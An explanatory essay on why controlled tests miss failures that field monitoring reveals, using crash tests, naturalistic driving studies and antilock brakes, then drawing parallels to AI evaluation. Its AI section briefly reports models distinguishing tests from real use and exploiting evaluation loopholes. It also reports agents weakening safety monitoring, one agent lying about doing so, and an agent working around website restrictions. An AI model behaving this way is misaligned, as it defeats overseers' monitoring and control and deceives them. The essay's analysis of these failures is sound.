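# Why controlled evaluations miss failures that field monitoring later reveals: evidence from road vehicles and AI systems

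## Three sources of evidence: test tracks, instrumented cars and crash records

Carmakers and safety regulators learn how a car performs from controlled tests before sale and field monitoring afterwards. In a controlled test, such as a braking run on a test track or a crash into a laboratory barrier, the tester chooses the conditions. Field monitoring is the systematic observation of a product in ordinary use. For cars, it includes crash records, recalls (a manufacturer's formal notices of a safety defect, with a remedy) and studies that put cameras in ordinary people's vehicles. The two kinds of evidence often disagree. Equipment that did well on the track has sometimes been much less effective on the road, and drivers crash in ways that no test included.

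AI developers now follow a similar sequence. They evaluate a model, release it, and then learn from recorded conversations and complaints how it behaves with users. Road safety researchers have done this for decades longer and have published counts of miles, crashes and injuries. Cars are therefore a good case for studying why tests miss failures, provided one knows what each source of vehicle evidence can reveal.

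### Controlled tests

In a braking test, an engineer fixes the road surface, the speed, the car's load, the human or robot driver and the object ahead. A second laboratory can repeat the run and expect nearly the same stopping distance. If the engineer changes only the tyres, any change in the distance comes from the tyres. Investigators can almost never isolate a cause this clearly from crash records. Controlled tests also take place before anyone has been hurt.

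*The 100-Car Naturalistic Driving Study* (Dingus, Klauer et al., 2006) credits test tracks and driving simulators with this head start, and with letting researchers rank risks by size. It also lists two weaknesses. A track test measures a stand-in for safety, such as stopping distance or reaction time, and researchers have to assume that the stand-in predicts crashes. People also drive differently in an experiment, and a volunteer who knows that a researcher is watching will probably not nod off or drive aggressively. In addition, a hazard that the experimenter left out of the design cannot turn up in the results.

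### Crash databases

A crash database contains records of real crashes, drawn from police reports, expert investigations or insurance claims. Databases differ in which crashes they include and who describes them.

The Fatality Analysis Reporting System, a US census of fatal crashes, aims to include every crash on a public road that kills someone within 30 days. Because it is a census rather than a sample, it is the best source for counting deaths. But it excludes crashes that everyone survives, so it cannot show on its own how often a given kind of crash is fatal. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, also long ran the General Estimates System, a national sample of police-reported crashes from minor to fatal. Its coders worked from the reports officers wrote after visiting the scene and interviewing the people involved.

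Crash investigations give more detail on fewer cases. NHTSA ran the Crashworthiness Data System (NASS-CDS) until 2015 and replaced it with the Crash Investigation Sampling System (CISS). In both, trained investigators study a sample of crashes serious enough to need a tow truck. They measure the damage to the vehicles, inspect the scene and match the damage to the occupants' injuries. *Exploring European Heavy Goods Vehicle Crashes Using a Three-Level Analysis* describes a similar German programme, GIDAS, whose teams go to injury crashes around Hannover and Dresden after a call from the police. They have covered about 30,000 crashes and record up to 3,000 variables for each.

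Insurance claims include many small collisions that nobody reported to the police, and insurers know exactly how many cars of each model they insure. But a claim file usually contains little information about how the crash happened.

Even 3,000 variables mostly describe what investigators can find after the impact. In *An Overview of the 100-Car Naturalistic Study and Findings*, Neale, Dingus and colleagues give the example of a police form that attributes a rear-end collision to "following too close". The driver may also have been tired or distracted, and traffic may have backed up from a junction behind a blind corner, but the form may not record any of this. The last few seconds before a crash pass too quickly for witnesses to remember well, and a driver who does remember may hide what happened out of embarrassment or fear of prosecution.

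### The 100-Car study

A naturalistic driving study provides evidence missing from track tests and crash reports. It records ordinary drivers in instrumented cars for months, with no experimenter present and no instructions on how to drive. The Virginia Tech Transportation Institute, a road safety research centre, ran the first large study, funded by NHTSA and the state of Virginia.

The team used flyers left on cars and newspaper advertisements to recruit people who commuted into or out of the Washington, DC, area. Seventy-eight of them had their own cars fitted with equipment and received $125 a month plus a bonus at the end. Another 22, all under 30 and without a car of a suitable model, got free use of a leased one. Replacements for participants who moved away or repeatedly crashed their leased cars raised the number of main drivers from 100 to 109. Another 132 relatives and friends borrowed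 the cars, bringing the total to 241 drivers. The team deliberately recruited extra drivers who were under 25 or drove high mileage, to record more crashes. Its crash rates therefore come from a somewhat riskier group than the American public, driving in city and suburban traffic.

Each car carried a computer, accelerometers, forward and rear radar, side sensors, a lane tracker, satellite positioning and a connection to the car's electronics. Five camera views covered the driver's face and hands, the road ahead and behind, and the passenger side. The engineers hid the face camera behind smoked plastic and the radar behind plastic number plates. Drivers seem to have stopped noticing the equipment within about an hour, and the recordings contain severe drowsiness, aggressive driving and many traffic violations. Still, the setting may not have been perfectly natural. People who switched from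 their own car to a leased one had more conflicts per mile in the leased car. This pattern recurred across the comparisons, but the numbers were too small to make it statistically significant.

The cars covered nearly 2 million miles and produced almost 43,000 hours of data, far too much for anyone to watch in search of a few dozen crashes, so the team used a trigger-and-review procedure. Software searched the sensor data for signs of trouble, such as braking at 0.76 g or a sideways acceleration of 0.8 g, where 1 g is the acceleration of a falling object. For each hit, it saved video and sensor readings from 60 seconds before the trigger to 30 seconds after. A trained reviewer then watched the clip and decided whether a real conflict had taken place. If so, the reviewer recorded what the car was doing, what set the event off, what the driver was doing and how the driver responded. Reviewers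 sorted real conflicts from false alarms at about 50 clips an hour.

Reviewers graded each real conflict as a crash, a near-crash or an incident. A crash was any contact, however slight, that measurably transferred energy. In a near-crash, only a rapid evasive manoeuvre by the driver or someone else prevented a crash. The manoeuvre had to come close to the vehicle's limits, and the guideline for braking was at least 0.5 g. Milder conflicts were incidents. Dingus and colleagues tried to replace the reviewers with a purely numerical rule for near-crashes, but failed because a car in a near-crash moves almost exactly as it does in many harmless situations. The radar also made errors, losing the car ahead during lane changes and picking up guard rails.

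Virginia Tech's press release and the full report both give 82 crashes, and the press release also lists 761 near-crashes and 8,295 incidents. But 13 of the crashes happened while the computer was still starting up, or lack complete data for another reason such as a failed camera, so most of the analysis uses the other 69. The near-crash and incident figures also include only events with complete data, so 69 is the right number to compare them with. Most of the 69 crashes were minor, including 36 light contacts or tyre strikes of a kind that no crash database contains. Police received reports of only 15 of the 82, from which the team concluded that the true number of collisions in towns and suburbs may be more than five times the number in police records.

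The best-known result is that the driver was inattentive just before the conflict began (within three seconds, according to the press release) in 78% of the crashes and 65% of the near-crashes. Earlier estimates were that distraction was involved in around 25% of crashes. Part of the increase comes from a wider definition of inattention. The team counted drowsiness and secondary tasks such as phone calls, but also glances at nothing in particular and glances at a mirror or blind spot. Checking a mirror is good driving, but the reviewers included it because they kept seeing drivers do it at the moment when the car ahead stopped.

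A track test could not have produced this figure, because the experimenter decides when the driver looks away. Such a test can measure how much later a distracted driver brakes, but not how often drivers are distracted. A police report could not have produced it either, because a glance leaves no trace for an officer to find. Police reports and instrumented-car data can differ widely on rear-end collisions. In 86% of the study's crashes with a vehicle ahead, the gap was still more than two seconds when the conflict began, so "following too close" hardly describes them. In 13 of 14 such crashes, the driver had been inattentive. Drowsiness contributed to 12% of all crashes in the study, compared with 2 to 4% in most estimates from crash databases.

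How dangerous inattention is remains a separate matter, and it cannot be read off the 78%. For that one needs exposure, the amount of use over which one counts failures, such as miles driven. The simplest calculation divides one by the other:

82 crashes ÷ 2 million miles = 41 crashes per million miles

Counting only the 15 police-reported crashes gives 7.5 per million miles, so the rate depends heavily on what counts as a crash. Dividing by miles also makes drivers comparable. Klauer, Dingus and colleagues (2009), in *Comparing Real-World Behaviors of Drivers With High versus Low Rates of Crashes*, split the participants by their rates and found about 1,438 crashes and near-crashes per million miles among the unsafe drivers and 195 among the safe ones. For a behaviour, exposure is the time people spend on it. Dialling a phone and talking on one were involved in almost the same number of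 crashes and near-crashes, but drivers spend far more time talking than dialling. After adjusting for that, Virginia Tech found that dialling a hand-held phone raised the risk almost threefold, while talking on one raised it by a factor of 1.3.

### The larger study, SHRP 2

The 100-Car study recorded 69 crashes, more than half of them trivial, which is too few to estimate risks well. Its team mostly dealt with this by also counting near-crashes. Guo, Klauer and colleagues (2010) report in *Evaluating the Relationship Between Near-Crashes and Crashes* that these were 10 to 15 times as frequent as crashes, but researchers dispute whether they predict crashes well enough. The other solution was a much bigger study, the Second Strategic Highway Research Program (SHRP 2), which recorded about 3,400 drivers at six sites between 2010 and 2013. The largest sites were in Seattle, Tampa and Buffalo.

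*Description of the SHRP 2 Naturalistic Database* (Hankey, Perez and McClafferty, 2016) explains how the study recorded driving and identified crashes. Each car had four cameras, forward radar and accelerometers. Because the law and the study's ethics required consent, staff went through almost 6.5 million trip files by hand to remove journeys by anyone who had not signed a form, and kept 5.5 million. A dozen trigger algorithms then searched those trips. One flagged braking harder than 0.65 g, and another flagged braking harder than 0.3 g on a freeway, where drivers seldom brake. Others flagged swerves or the activation of antilock brakes. The team set the thresholds low enough to catch most real events and accepted many false alarms, since reviewers would check every hit on video. Participants could also press a button to flag an event, and site staff reported unexplained damage. Together,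 these methods identified 1,549 crashes and 2,705 near-crashes. Other accounts give slightly different totals because the database went through several versions.

Dingus, in *Naturalistic Driving Studies Fatigue Results*, puts the distance at about 32.5 million miles. That gives about 48 crashes per million miles, close to the earlier study's 41, but only about 83 near-crashes per million miles, compared with 380 in the earlier study. The studies differed in their drivers, places and triggers, and a count of near-crashes depends on how thoroughly researchers look for them, so the lower rate doesn't show that near-crashes had become less common on American roads.

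The SHRP 2 team also gave more attention to exposure from the start. They drew 20,000 random clips of ordinary driving, called baselines, with at least one from every driver and more from those who spent longer on the road. Hankey and colleagues explain that drivers check their mirrors so often that mirror checks will appear before many crashes, and that without baselines an analyst could easily mistake these checks for a cause.

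Researchers can use baselines to calculate an odds ratio, which compares the odds of finding a behaviour before a crash with the odds of finding it in ordinary driving. Distraction played a part in 68.3% of the more serious SHRP 2 crashes, according to Likelier's *Driver crash risk factors and prevalence evaluation using naturalistic driving data*, an online summary of the main analysis. But drivers are also doing something distracting more than half the time in ordinary driving. Odds of 68 to 32 against odds of roughly 50 to 50 give a ratio of about 2, and the published estimate is 2.0. Distraction therefore roughly doubles the risk of a crash, a smaller effect than its presence in two out of three crashes might suggest.

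Some behaviours are much riskier than the average. The main analysis used 905 crashes that caused injury or property damage. Virginia Tech's *Researchers determine driver risks using large-scale, crash-only naturalistic database* (2016) reports that driving while visibly angry, sad or agitated raised the risk nearly tenfold, and driving well above the speed limit raised it about thirteenfold. *Analysis of the distraction impact on driving performance across driving styles* reports an estimate of about 6.1 for texting. Following too closely and applying make-up, both long suspected of raising the risk, hardly appeared in the crashes.

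The analysts compared each behaviour with "model driving", in which the driver was alert, attentive and sober, and Dingus notes that this comparison raises the odds ratios. The sample was also limited to volunteers. The SHRP 2 crashes that the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety analysed for its own study of phone use included no deaths, so that study's estimates may not apply to fatal crashes.

Researchers disagree more sharply about whether video can detect mental distraction. Earlier naturalistic research had found no danger in merely talking on a phone, which David Strayer, a scientist at the University of Utah, called completely at odds with his own findings. In the Los Angeles Times' *Texting, dialing while driving raise crash risk, study confirms* (2014), Strayer argued that video can show where drivers look but not whether their minds are wandering. Dingus replies that if absent-mindedness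 caused many crashes, the SHRP 2 recordings should show many drivers who looked straight ahead and still reacted late or not at all, and they show very few. Hands-free phone use was associated with only 2 of the 905 crashes. His argument is fair for crashes as a whole, but two crashes are too few to tell us much about the risk of a hands-free call to the person making it. The evidence on hand-held calls has moved towards Strayer's view. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's *Large naturalistic study provides new window on driver distraction* found that simply talking on a phone did raise the odds of a crash significantly once the institute's researchers had removed tyre strikes from the data. Test tracks and simulators are useful here because, unlike instrumented cars, they let researchers deliberately occupy a driver's mind and measure the delay in braking.

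### The same terms for AI models

Most of this vocabulary carries over to AI models such as those behind chatbots and coding assistants.

| Road vehicles | AI models |
|---|---|
| Controlled test on a track or in a crash laboratory | Pre-deployment evaluation: a controlled test of a model or system before release |
| Sale | Release to users |
| Recordings from instrumented cars | Logs of conversations and of the actions a model takes |
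| Sensor trigger, then video review | Automated filter, then a grader: a model or person that labels an output as showing a given behaviour or not |
| Crash database | Collected incident reports |
| Exposure in miles driven | Exposure in conversations held or tasks attempted |

In a pre-deployment evaluation, the developer chooses the prompts, tools and scoring rule, as an engineer chooses the surface and speed on a test track. The results are fairly repeatable, and the developer can change one thing at a time. Incident reports resemble police reports because somebody has to notice a failure and report it, usually without a full record of what led up to it. Exposure matters as much for AI systems as it does for cars. If complaints double while use triples, the model is failing less often per conversation, even though total complaints have risen. The unit used to measure exposure also matters,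 because a one-line question and an agent's eight hours of programming may each count as one session.

The parallel between road vehicles and AI systems is weakest for logs. Virginia Tech alone received more than $50 million for its part in SHRP 2, while an AI company that runs a model on its own servers can record every exchange as a by-product of providing the service. It gets no such record from a model that customers download and run themselves. A company's logs show what the user asked and what the model answered, but seldom whether the user followed the advice or came to harm. A crash database, by contrast, records the injury but not the seconds before it.

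## Situations the test does not include

A crash test checks one part of the car, using one barrier, one speed and particular dummies. Carmakers design for those conditions because buyers compare the scores. A car can therefore earn the top score and still protect people badly in a kind of crash the test does not include. Crash records have revealed several such gaps, and the best documented is in frontal crashes.

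### Small overlap crashes

Most modern cars have two lengthwise metal rails behind the front bumper. In a frontal crash, the rails crumple and absorb energy, which helps the cabin keep its shape. But the rails sit some way in from the car's edges. According to *Development of a Frontal Small Overlap Crashworthiness Evaluation Test* (2013), about 20% of the car's width on each side has no structure that absorbs crash energy.

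For decades, neither of the main US frontal tests struck that outer strip alone. NHTSA's test, which dates from the 1970s, sends a car at 35 mph into a rigid barrier as wide as the car. In the 1990s, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by car insurers, found that real crashes were often more lopsided. IIHS's *Using real-world crash data to develop new crash tests* (2019) reports that the damage covered two-thirds of the front or less in more than half of the frontal crashes that ended with a tow. IIHS therefore added a "moderate overlap" test in 1995, in which 40% of the front, on the driver's side, hits a crushable barrier at 40 mph. Most models did badly at first. By 2016, every model rated for more than four years had earned the top rating, "good".

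*Full Frontal Crashes* (Zuby, 2009) describes an IIHS study of how people wearing seat belts in good-rated vehicles still died or suffered serious injuries in frontal crashes. Researchers found 116 such drivers and front passengers in the Crashworthiness Data System for 2000 to 2006. All but one of the vehicles also had four or five stars out of five in NHTSA's test. The researchers sorted the crashes by pattern of damage, then judged whether the injuries came mainly from the cabin collapsing inwards, from the way the belts and airbags worked, or from the person's age, health or build.

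Only 6% of these people had been in full-width crashes like NHTSA's test, and none of them died. Small overlaps, in which the object struck only the outer edge of the front, made up 24% of the cases and 43% of the crashes in which a lot of the car's structure had pushed into the cabin. Moderate overlaps made up another 24%, but in about half of those the cabin had held up well, and the rest happened at much higher speeds than the test. In a further 19%, the middle of the front hit a tree or pole, a type of crash that neither organisation's ratings covered.

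The 24% is a share of the harm that remained after carmakers had responded to the earlier tests. If carmakers prevent most injuries in full-width crashes, every other kind of crash accounts for a larger share of the injuries that remain, even if people crash as before. Zuby makes this point about the 6%, which he thinks would have been much higher 20 or 30 years earlier. The study was therefore a good guide to where a new test might help, but it couldn't show how common small overlaps are or how dangerous they are compared with other crashes.

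NHTSA asked the same question that year, looking only at deaths. In *Fatalities in Frontal Crashes Despite Seat Belts and Air Bags*, Bean, Kahane and colleagues (2009) reviewed 122 deaths of belted front occupants in vehicles from model year 2000 onwards, discussing each file until they agreed on what had made the crash fatal. They judged that 49 of the crashes were exceedingly severe or freakish, beyond what a better car could be expected to handle. The largest group among the rest was 29 crashes in which the car was hit at a corner, at an angle or both. Another 17 people died when their vehicles ran under the back or side of a heavy vehicle, and 15 were unusually frail, most of them elderly. Hardly anyone died in a crash that resembled the existing tests unless it was extremely violent or the victim was unusually vulnerable. The tests had worked for the crashes they represented, but many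 of the remaining deaths came from crashes in which the car's main structures barely engaged with whatever it hit.

Estimates of how much harm small overlaps cause across all cars are lower. An analysis published by NHTSA (2011) counted occupants in frontal and angled impacts from 2005 to 2008, whatever rating the car had. Small overlaps accounted for about 15% of seriously injured occupants and 14% of those killed. Weighted to represent the whole country, the figures were 16% and 11%. The count also depended on how the analysts searched. The database's standard damage codes describe bent sheet metal but not which structures carried the load, and a search by those codes alone found only about 10% of the serious injuries and 9% of the deaths. The analysts found the other cases from measurements of how deeply each car had crushed.

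Prasad, Dalmotas and German produced an even lower estimate in *The Incidence and Severity of Small Overlap Frontal Crashes in NASS-CDS*, a study funded by the carmakers' trade association. They started with 746 belted drivers who had died or been seriously injured in frontal crashes, picked out the likely corner impacts, and compared the wrecks with cars that IIHS had crashed in its later small overlap test. Thirty-one were a good match, or about 4% of the 746, and another 26 were a moderate match, which raises the share to 7.6%.

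The gap between 4% and 24% probably has more to do with how each study defined a small overlap crash than with IIHS's decision to study only cars with good ratings. When Prasad and colleagues limited their own analysis to such cars, their estimates stayed below 10%. IIHS counted a crash as a small overlap if the main force had passed outside the rails, while Prasad and colleagues required the wreck to look like a car from one particular test. Their standard is strict, since a test can lead to designs that also help in crashes that look rather different. Insurers and carmakers both had an interest in the answer, and neither figure is a neutral measure of how much a new test would achieve.

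### The 2012 test and the untested side

IIHS engineers needed one test to represent many kinds of small overlap crash. They ran 16 crashes with three car models in up to six set-ups, including collisions between two cars and impacts with a pole. The rails were barely involved in any set-up. The barrier or other car struck the front wheel and drove it back towards the driver's feet. The car slid sideways, away from the object, while the dummy kept moving forwards, and the steering wheel often shifted towards the middle of the car. As a result, the dummy's head could slide off the airbag or miss it.

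One of the three models, the Volvo S60, did best in every set-up it went through. The engineers concluded that a design that helps in one small overlap crash will help in others, so they settled on a single test, in which 25% of the car's front hits a rigid barrier at 40 mph. One consistent winner among three models is fairly weak evidence for that conclusion. Volvo had also run similar tests of its own since the late 1980s, which explains the S60's success. Swedish researchers reported in 1993 that severe partial overlaps made up 3% of frontal crashes but 14% of the moderate or worse injuries.

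In the first results, released in 2012, only 3 of 11 midsize luxury and near-luxury cars earned a rating of good or acceptable, while four rated marginal and four poor (Claims Journal, 2012). The structure of a Lexus IS pushed up to ten times as far into the cabin as a Volvo's, and a Volkswagen CC lost its driver's door. By 2016, 13 carmakers had responded by changing the structure of 97 models, and nearly three-quarters of those models then earned a good rating.

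The test struck only the driver's side, because every car has a driver and many carry no passenger. In 2016, IIHS took seven small SUVs with good ratings and crashed them on the passenger's side. *Small overlap gap* (IIHS, 2016) reports that only the Hyundai Tucson would have earned a good rating there too. Three would have rated acceptable, two marginal and one, the Toyota RAV4, poor. The RAV4's structure came 13 inches further into the cabin on the passenger's side than on the driver's, and its door opened.

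When the engineers removed the bumper covers, they saw that the RAV4 and the Nissan Rogue had different structures on the left and right. Two other models looked symmetrical but still did much worse on the passenger's side. IIHS thinks their makers probably used stronger or slightly thicker metal on the driver's side only.

Cars are never perfectly symmetrical, since the steering column and pedals need supports that also brace the driver's side. IIHS also says that the small differences in the Tucson and the Honda CR-V could be normal variation between tests. To check the larger differences in other models, it repeated the older 40% overlap test on the right (passenger's) side of the RAV4 and the CR-V, and both did well. Carmakers sell many of the same models in countries that drive on the left, where testers run the 40% test on the right side of the car. Only IIHS ran the small overlap test,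 and it tested only the left side. The RAV4 did well on both sides in the 40% test but was weak on the right in the small overlap test, which is good evidence that its maker had designed for the test.

IIHS had encouraged carmakers to start with the driver's side if that let them improve more models sooner, so it would be unfair to call this cheating. Drivers did get better protection. IIHS found the gap by staging a crash that it had previously left out, not through crash records, and its results don't show how many passengers died because of the difference. More than 1,600 front passengers died in US frontal crashes in 2014, but that figure includes every kind of frontal crash.

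IIHS then added the passenger's side to its ratings. *Ten out of 13 midsize cars earn good ratings* (IIHS, 2017) reports that none of the 13 cars had the severe structural weaknesses found in some of the SUVs. The main remaining problem was airbags that let the passenger's head slide off. The comparison with the SUVs is loose because these were different models in a different class, but IIHS's engineers thought some carmakers had clearly taken notice of the 2016 results.

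### People the dummies did not represent

In the 2012 test, the readings from the dummy's head, neck and chest were good in all 11 cars. Yet crash investigators had seen many serious upper-body injuries in real cars with similar damage. IIHS suggested several reasons for the difference. The dummy represents a man of average size, sits in a fixed position chosen by engineers, and is stiffer than a person. It also measures sideways forces poorly. In several of the tests its head just missed part of the car's structure, which a real driver's head might have hit. IIHS therefore also marked cars down for how the dummy moved and for side airbags that failed to inflate.

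The 40% test left out the back seat for even longer, until 2022, when IIHS put a second dummy behind the driver dummy. The second dummy is the size of a small woman or a 12-year-old. All 15 small SUVs in the first round had good ratings in the original test. With the extra dummy, two earned a good rating and nine a poor one, according to IIHS's *New crash test spotlights lagging protection for rear passengers* (2022). Crash records had again prompted the change. In vehicles from model year 2007 onwards, belted people in the back had a 46% higher risk of fatal injury than belted people in the front. This was because carmakers had improved the belts and airbags in the front seats but made few of these improvements in the back, not because the back seat had become more dangerous.

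Front airbags also killed children in the 1990s, some in crashes mild enough that an adult would have walked away. An airbag has to fill the space in front of an adult within a fraction of a second, so it can strike a child sitting close to it with enough force to kill. The standard tests used adult dummies in a normal seating position. A good score showed that the airbag would protect someone of that size sitting there, but the tests did not measure the risk that it might kill someone smaller. These children would have been safer in a car with no airbag, even though that car would have done worse in the test.

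According to Public Citizen, a consumer group, a transport law Congress passed in 1998 required NHTSA to improve protection for people of all sizes in moderate and fast crashes, and to minimise the danger of airbags to infants, children and others, especially in slow crashes. One remedy was an airbag that inflates less forcefully in a slow crash. Even with later improvements, IIHS's *Small cars falter in updated moderate overlap crash test* still calls the back seat the safest place for young children.

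### Pedestrians in the dark

Automatic emergency braking (AEB) detects an imminent collision and brakes without driver input. Some versions also detect pedestrians. IIHS began rating these in 2019, using daylight tests in which dummies crossed the road or walked along its edge. Within two years, pedestrian AEB was available on nearly nine out of ten new models, and almost half of the systems IIHS tested earned its top rating, "superior".

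Cicchino (2022), in *Effects of automatic emergency braking systems on pedestrian crash risk*, examined whether the systems prevented crashes on the road. The study used nearly 1,500 police-reported pedestrian crashes involving models on which the system was optional, so that otherwise identical cars could be compared with and without it. Buyers who pay for the option may drive differently or cover different distances, and Cicchino dealt with this in two ways.

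The first method counted pedestrian crashes per insured vehicle per year and adjusted for such things as the driver's age and the quality of the headlights. The second, called quasi-induced exposure, needs no count of vehicles or miles. It compares pedestrian crashes with a kind of crash that the system cannot affect, which serves as the measure of exposure. To take invented numbers, suppose that cars without the system have 100 pedestrian crashes for every 1,000 of the unaffected kind, and cars with it have 73:

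(73 ÷ 1,000) ÷ (100 ÷ 1,000) = 0.73, a reduction of 27%

The two methods agreed closely, with reductions of 25% and 27% in all pedestrian crashes and of 29% and 30% in those that caused an injury. But the averages concealed large differences between conditions. For about 650 of the crashes, the records gave details of the light, the speed limit and what the car was doing. IIHS's *Pedestrian crash avoidance systems cut crashes* (2022) reports these results:

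| Condition | Change in the odds of a pedestrian crash with AEB |
|---|---|
| Daylight | 32% lower |
| Dawn, dusk or night, with artificial light | 33% lower |
| Night, no street lighting | No difference |
| Speed limit of 25 mph or less | 32% lower |
| Speed limit of 30 to 35 mph | 34% lower |
| Speed limit of 50 mph or more | No difference |
| Car turning | No difference |

In 2020, about 36% of fatal pedestrian crashes happened in the dark without lighting, compared with 14% of all pedestrian crashes. So a system that prevents a quarter of pedestrian crashes may prevent a much smaller share of pedestrian deaths. The two methods gave estimated reductions of 3% and 21% in crashes that killed or seriously injured the pedestrian, and neither reduction was statistically significant.

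Fairly few of the 650 crashes happened in the dark, so the analysis could have missed a small benefit there. But the track results are consistent with the crash data. When IIHS ran eight small SUVs through its daytime procedure in full darkness, most did markedly worse. Those that would have rated superior by day typically fell one level with their high beams on and two levels with low beams. The exception was a Volkswagen that relied only on radar, which does not need light. It did as well at night as by day, but its daytime performance was the worst of the eight.

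IIHS then added a night test to its ratings in August 2022, with the light around the track kept below 1 lux, about that of a full moon. IIHS's *Few vehicles excel in new nighttime test of pedestrian autobrake* (2022) reports that only 4 of the first 23 vehicles earned a superior rating, and 12 earned either the lowest rating, "basic", or no credit. In daylight, 19 of the same 23 had earned one of the two highest ratings, superior or advanced.

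Even the new test covers only some of the conditions in which the field study had found no benefit. Its top speed is 37 mph, the road is dry and the car never turns, so it provides little evidence about fast roads or junctions. Under the conditions it covers, the systems seem to have improved. The American motoring organisation AAA found that the cars it tested avoided a pedestrian dummy in 60% of night-time runs in 2025, up from none in 2019, according to the AASHTO Journal's *AAA: Pedestrian Safety Systems for Vehicles Improving*.

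The test also leaves out variation in clothing, since IIHS's standard pedestrian dummies wear a black shirt and blue trousers. In *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, Kidd and Spivey (2024) drove three 2023 models towards a dummy at 25 mph and varied its clothes and the lighting. A Subaru Forester avoided the dummy in every run but one. A Honda CR-V, which had earned an advanced rating in the night test, hit it in 84% of runs, and a Mazda CX-5 hit it in 88%. Neither of these two cars slowed at all when the dummy wore reflective strips on its limbs, like those road workers wear to help drivers see them.

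The results in IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025) were also erratic. With the dummy in white and no street lighting, the CR-V did not slow. It slowed by 95% with 10 lux of light at the crossing, but by only 62% with 20 lux. An engineer who had tested it at 10 lux would reasonably have expected it to do at least as well in brighter light. This was a track study of three cars, and nobody has shown from crash records that cars with AEB hit road workers more often than other pedestrians. But the study does show that passing a test in one condition may be weak evidence of how a car will perform in a condition that looks easier.

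### Untested uses of AI models

An AI developer's pre-deployment evaluations also cover only the uses and misuses that somebody thought of. Crash testers know that frontal crashes vary mainly in speed, angle, the object struck and the overlap, which is the share of the vehicle's front that hits the object. Once they saw overlap as a scale from 0 to 100%, they could tell that no test covered the range below 40%. Requests to a chatbot have no comparable scale, so a developer can't easily see which kinds its tests have missed.

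AI policy researchers call the difference between a system's test results and its behaviour in use the "evaluation gap". The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts, covers "general-purpose" AI, which can perform many kinds of task in many settings. At least 700 million people were using the leading systems every week when the report came out in February 2026, and testers are very unlikely to anticipate everything that so many people will try. Bengio, Clare and colleagues warn that testing before release has become harder and that dangerous capabilities could go undetected, because models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. These problems arise even in situations that the tests include.

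Bengio and colleagues also describe the abilities of AI systems as "jagged", meaning that a system may do well at a hard task and fail at one that seems simpler. Testers cannot try every case, so they have to assume that a model that handles one case will handle similar ones. Jaggedness makes that assumption risky, as it was with the CR-V, which braked less in brighter light. It also makes repairs hard to judge. A developer who finds a failure can add it to the tests and train the model until it passes, but the model may then be safe in that case and little better in similar ones, like an SUV with only its left corner strengthened.

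The problem grows with agents, AI systems that carry out tasks using tools such as a web browser, because the situation includes everything the agent can reach. Fortune reported that OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving by mid-October 2026. A few days later, ABC News reported OpenAI's account of two cases in which agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied doing so. Someone testing whether a model will sabotage its monitoring would probably write scenarios that give it a reason to, and could easily leave out routine instructions like these. OpenAI said the cause might be "benign" over-persistence but that it had no satisfying explanation, so it is hard to say which test would have caught the problem.

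Anthropic reported the same month that its model Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of which belonged to US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Some of these actions occurred during Anthropic's own evaluations, which gave Claude live internet access. A sealed copy of a website would let testers check whether a model respects a restriction without putting the real site's owner at risk. Anthropic called the impact minimal, but it suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. The suspension protects outsiders, but it also means the tests no longer include a situation that agents will still encounter in ordinary use.

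## People who behave differently from test drivers

A test can reproduce real roads, speeds and weather and still mislead, because a test driver knows what is coming and what to do about it. Antilock brakes (ABS), the best-documented case, did very well on the track, but crash records later showed almost no overall reduction in fatal crashes.

### Antilock brakes on the track and on the road

In an emergency, few drivers press the brake pedal with the right force. Some press too gently and take longer to stop. Others press so hard that the wheels lock. If the front wheels lock, the car slides straight ahead however the driver turns the steering wheel, and if the rear wheels lock, it may spin. When ABS senses that a wheel is about to lock, it releases and reapplies that wheel's brake many times a second. The driver only has to keep pressing firmly and can still steer.

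Between 1988 and 1991, NHTSA tested 14 vehicles that had ABS on all four wheels, braking hard with the system on and with it off. Kahane and Dang (2009), in *The Long-Term Effect of ABS in Passenger Cars and LTVs*, report that no vehicle turned sideways in any of 494 straight-line stops with ABS on. With it off, the vehicles turned to some degree in 72 of 88 stops on wet Jennite, a slippery road sealant. ABS shortened the typical stop by 5% on dry concrete and by 14% on wet asphalt or concrete. But it lengthened stops on gravel by 28%, because it keeps the wheels from locking, and locked wheels push up a heap of gravel that slows the car. In 1991, Congress told NHTSA to consider new brake standards for cars, including a requirement for ABS.

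By 1994, enough cars with ABS had crashed for NHTSA to check the track results. Kahane (1994), in *Preliminary Evaluation of the Effectiveness of Antilock Brake Systems for Passenger Cars*, compared cars from the first two model years with ABS with the same models from the last two years without it. This was quasi-induced exposure, the method later used for pedestrian AEB, with collisions between vehicles on dry roads, where ABS made little difference, as the comparison group. The national records of fatal crashes from 1989 to 1993 gave these counts:

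| Type of fatal crash | Cars without ABS | Cars with ABS |
|---|---|---|
| Several vehicles, dry road (the comparison group) | 1,021 | 858 |
| Several vehicles, wet road | 246 | 158 |
| One vehicle running off the road | 431 | 463 |

The ratios give the effect of ABS:

Wet roads: (158 ÷ 858) ÷ (246 ÷ 1,021) = 0.76, a reduction of 24%

Running off the road: (463 ÷ 858) ÷ (431 ÷ 1,021) = 1.28, an increase of 28%

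Fatal collisions with pedestrians and cyclists also fell, by 27%, but a 28% increase in run-off-road crashes cancelled out the gains from antilock brakes (ABS). A separate IIHS study found the same increase. In 1996, NHTSA indefinitely postponed any requirement for ABS.

The track tests had led engineers to expect the reduction on wet roads, but gave no sign that more cars would leave the road. If anything, a car that stays straight and steerable should leave it less often.

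The track tests also left out other drivers, including anyone following the test car. Evans (1998), in *Antilock Brake Systems and Risk of Different Types of Crashes in Traffic*, studied police-reported crashes of seven General Motors models in five states. On wet roads, cars with ABS were about 32% less likely to run into the vehicle ahead but about 30% more likely to be hit from behind. A car that stops in a shorter distance leaves less room for the driver behind it, who may have brakes without ABS. These figures are approximate because Evans, who worked for General Motors, had to assume that ABS does not affect how often a car is hit in the side. Kahane saw the same pattern in other data.

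### NHTSA's search for the cause

NHTSA set up a research programme of nine tasks to explain the run-off-road crashes. Investigators read 257 reports of single-vehicle crashes and found nothing conclusive. The programme's experiments and surveys mostly tested four explanations: faulty hardware, drivers who did not understand ABS, panic steering, and drivers who took more risks because they trusted their brakes.

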